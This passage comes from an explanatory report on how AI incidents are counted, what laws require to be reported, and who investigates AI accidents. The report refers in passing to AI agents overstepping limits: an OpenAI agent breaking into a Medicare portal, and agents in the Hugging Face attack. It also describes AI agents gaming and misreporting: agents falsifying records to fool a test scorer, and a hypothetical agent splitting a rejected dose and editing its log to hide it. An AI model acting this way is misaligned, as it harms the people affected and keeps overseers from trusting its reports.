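The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's October 2025 figure that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to all chatbots in both years. The growth in conversations therefore reflects only the growth in users. The falling share of harmful responses comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers found a 59 percent probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen. In 32 percent of their simulations, the direction was unclear. They could not classify the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not report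 their attempts.

### One incident or thousands

The databases don't count failures in a common unit, and a single entry can cover many incidents. Two of the 12 entries for 2025 in the chatbot example summarise problems affecting many people, and the researchers used software to estimate that all 12 together represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry for a news story about more than 300 incidents that the Observatory counted in July. The monitor's automatically generated explanation for this entry mentions injury to people, but the entry's harm labels list only psychological harm and harm to the public interest.

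Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of counting unit as an open problem. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident. Under that rule, a fault adds one to the total whether it harms one person or a million.

*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a September Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most not known to have caused real-world harm. Three weeks later, OpenAI's own list had only 19 cases. The two figures need not conflict, because a company may record every forbidden action internally and publish only the cases it considers important.

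### What never gets recorded

Most collections of AI failures depend on press reports. Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over harms that are slow or widely spread. Press interest can also change independently of the number of accidents. The OECD notes that media coverage of AI incidents has grown but fallen as a share of all AI news. The share also falls when newspapers write more about investment or new products, so the decline does not show that AI became safer.

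Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves. The companies' warnings to investors covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. The researchers suggest that companies mainly disclose risks that could cost them money.

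Near misses are mostly absent from collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but somebody has to notice one and make it public. Sidhu and colleagues observe that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The Therac-20's blown fuses, an early sign of the fault that later killed patients in Texas, would probably not have appeared in any of these collections.

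The Observatory relies on X instead of the press, which brings different biases. Most people who posted its 2026 cases were software developers using AI at work, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. Hospitals are less likely to post a screenshot when an agent ignores an instruction. The Observatory thinks its figures are too low.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to distinguish a real increase in incidents from growing interest in the subject. Incidents grew 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming does not fully explain the increase. But the number of people using agents may have grown just as fast, and the researchers had no figure for that. The increase also did not continue steadily. According to the OECD entry, July's total of more than 300 was nearly double June's, so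 June's was probably well below the 319 counted in the month to March 12, unless the method had changed.

### What the databases show about causes

The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm has happened, and they give a minimum for how often. They are much weaker evidence about causes. Annotators had to guess at about half of the first labels in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which covered 41 incidents, or about 12 percent of the database at the time. Ezell and colleagues say that public entries mostly support broad categories. For example, an entry may suggest that a model is biased, but not whether the bias came from the instructions given to the people who rated its answers in training.

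Other studies of these databases mostly address different questions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 news articles from the three main databases to classify how organisations respond to incidents. Its categories cover only responses reported in the media, so a company's quiet repair of a model would not appear.

Incidents involving AI agents are no better documented. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases in four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, but many have too little public information to grade or interpret easily. The list also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, and its compilers cannot rule out much worse ones that companies never reported or noticed.

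Internal records can support firmer conclusions than public databases. Chen and colleagues could assign causes to severe incidents at Microsoft because they had the engineers' reports, which no public database contains.

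## Who investigates AI accidents, and what must be reported?

Most of the evidence about why an AI system failed stays inside the company that runs it. Laws addressed the same problem in aviation, and people who want better investigations of AI accidents often use aviation as a model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026).

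### The aviation model

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets and enforces the rules for flying, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. They are separate agencies because an accident may be partly the FAA's fault. The NTSB can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, but it cannot fine anyone or order a repair. It makes recommendations, which the FAA may decline.

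Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, states that the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law supports this by keeping the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines must immediately report accidents and certain serious incidents, and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders for investigators.

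Near misses are reported through a separate system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and removes their names before sharing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime. NASA suits this role because it has no power over a pilot's licence.

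Parts of this model depend on accidents being few, large and visible. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and there are few enough of them for a team to spend a year or more on each. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the only evidence may be log entries that the victim never reads and a transcript that the developer soon deletes. AI companies have also recorded tens of thousands of incidents, far too many to investigate individually. The United States has a thousand or more aviation accidents a year, mainly involving small planes, and even the NTSB gives most of them much less attention than an airliner crash.

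An investigator of AI accidents could examine every severe incident and a random sample of the minor ones. If 5 percent of minor incidents shared a cause, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling works only if companies report minor incidents. An independent investigator, preserved evidence and protection for people who report near misses would be useful however many accidents there are.

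### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

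Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to national authorities. The provider has two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days if someone died and 15 days otherwise. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule protects aircraft wreckage.

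It is unclear whether Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act binds anyone yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone the obligations for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI in products that already had their own safety rules to August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable since August 2, 2026, to AI in some of those regulated products. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it does not have a high-risk system yet. They also include the duty of users such as hospitals to tell the provider about a serious incident.

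Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

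1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

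A developer therefore has to report an event that has harmed nobody only if the model deceived the developer.

The Hugging Face attack probably did not meet this definition. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. Agents falsified some of their records to fool a test's scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) writes that lawmakers have yet to address the problem of serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophe.

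New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the June 2025 version of its order, a company has five days to report a serious crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly. The order covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report that its cars had passed stopped school buses.

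### Would anyone have to report a near miss?

Suppose the hospital's agent again splits a rejected dose into two orders, but this time the nurse notices and gives the child only one of them. The agent runs on a frontier model that the agent's maker rents from a developer.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would this near miss require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Start date has passed, but its reach is unclear | No, because nobody suffered harm |
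| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | No, for the same reason |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, because there was no injury and the agent did not deceive the model's developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No, because it uses California's definition |
| NHTSA's crash order | June 2025 version | No, because it covers only vehicle crashes |
| EU medical device rules | In force | Yes, if the agent counts as a medical device |

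The medical device rules are older than the AI laws, but they are the only ones in the table that would cover this case. They count a malfunction as a serious incident if it might have led to death or a serious decline in health. The FDA likewise requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Lawmakers can evidently write a workable definition of a near miss. But an agent that only passes on a doctor's orders might not count as a medical device, and then nobody would have to report the event.

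The result would change little if the agent had also edited its log to hide the split, because California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer, and the agent would have deceived the hospital. If the child had died, whether California required a report would depend on whether splitting an order counts as loss of control.

Some researchers want developers to report all incidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could overwhelm the authorities if officials have to read each report. But a harm that looks trivial in one report may turn out to be serious when it appears in thousands.

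### Cruise's incomplete account

A duty to report helps only if the reports are complete. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

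Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that employees had intended to play the full video, but connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or in full. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they wanted to rely on the video to show what had happened. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

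This omission hid the part of the accident for which the automated system was most responsible. An official reading the remaining facts would have concluded that a human driver caused the crash and that the taxi braked hard.

The department learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

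The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not carry passengers in California without them. Developers of AI agents need no comparable permit in the United States, so regulators there have less leverage over a developer that gives an incomplete account of an accident.

### The Medicare breach

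In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay like this can include both the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it takes to report it. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover Claude's false murder tip, then about ten days to inform the Philadelphia police. A 15-day deadline would have made no difference there, because reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Whether a strict deadline would have helped Australia depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach.

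Such deadlines can discourage a company from looking for problems, since it has nothing to report until it finds one. A duty to monitor agents and search their transcripts would address this more directly. The American and EU laws described above also have companies report to authorities in those jurisdictions, so none of them would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

### Who investigates now

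At least six kinds of organisation investigate AI incidents, and their powers differ greatly:

| Investigator | Access to evidence | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| METR and other invited outsiders | Whatever the developer agrees to | By agreement | The outsiders publish, but the developer can usually redact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own test records, and models by agreement | Its own tests and research | The institute publishes |
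| NTSB | Can compel evidence | Transport accidents | The NTSB publishes its findings |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel evidence | Possible breaches of consumer protection or competition law | Mostly confidential until it takes action |
| European Commission | Can demand information and evaluate models | Possible breaches of the AI Act | The Commission decides, within limits on revealing trade secrets |

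None of the six has both an aviation investigator's powers and a remit that covers AI agents in general. The NTSB comes closest, but it could not have investigated the Hugging Face attack because no vehicle was involved.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency is looking for violations of the law, so the companies' lawyers have good reason to be cautious about what they volunteer. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and announced plans for a subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

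Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing. The exemption could matter a great deal for the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents ran an unreleased model.

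The UK's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in one of its own tests, in which it had allowed Claude Mythos 5 to access the internet. Anthropic says such access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. The institute's own decision had therefore contributed to the accident it was investigating, a conflict of interest that aviation avoids by using a separate investigator.

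### What invited outsiders may see and say

METR's access has grown quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought for a general risk assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees discuss confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it, while the outside investigators at OpenAI had six days.

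In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The terms for publication differ even between two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report. For the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on October 20, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication, but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, had a better safeguard. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly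 on the redacted information.

This safeguard proved useful in a companion assessment published the same day. METR reported there that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers cannot check that evidence, but they know it exists and that METR relied on it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

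METR's conclusions are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In the November review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The point about authority is harder to answer because, however independent its staff are, METR cannot demand a transcript or stay after the company has asked it to leave.

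According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, which could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigators could not run the main model. Investigators invited by a company get only the access it is willing to offer, but a law could guarantee the access METR describes.

### Proposals for a permanent investigator

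Fortune calls for an AI regulator that can investigate incidents and compel companies to turn over evidence. Three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposals, none of which is law, are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

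All three would let the government block dangerous models. That would give it leverage like California's over Cruise, but it could also create a conflict of interest. If the regulator cleared a model that later caused an accident, its own staff would have to judge whether it had made a mistake. A separate investigator with no power to approve models would avoid that conflict, as the NTSB does in aviation.

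Federal law could also weaken state reporting rules. Transformer reports that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden many of them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the draft not clearly better than passing no bill.

Companies object that investigators would see secrets. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as how it trains its models. An organisation that held such information from several developers would be an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from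 a leak, it restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names for the models (METR, 2026). Developers already accept the real risk of a leak when they give METR access to such information.

Expertise is scarcer in AI than in transport, and many of the people who have it work for AI companies or have friends there. A permanent body could train its own investigators between accidents and set stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but it would still need enough people. *The situation we are in*, an account from inside METR, describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development.

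The cost would be modest by government standards. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*, and the NTSB has recently received about $140 million a year to cover all forms of transport. Computing for AI analysts could add a good deal to the cost.

The most serious objection is that compulsory investigations could discourage voluntary disclosure. Much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from companies that searched their own records and published what they found. If every disclosure led to a subpoena, companies might search less thoroughly or describe their findings more vaguely. Losing voluntary disclosure would matter less for severe accidents, which companies should have to disclose anyway, than for near misses that outsiders would not otherwise discover.

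Trout and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose severe incidents, much as listed companies in the United States must disclose serious cyberattacks. For other incidents, they suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on one run by NASA.

Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation. A near-miss report could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the incident might be enough to identify the company. Protecting the individual employees who send in reports might be easier. SB 53 already forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does not cover reports of every near miss.
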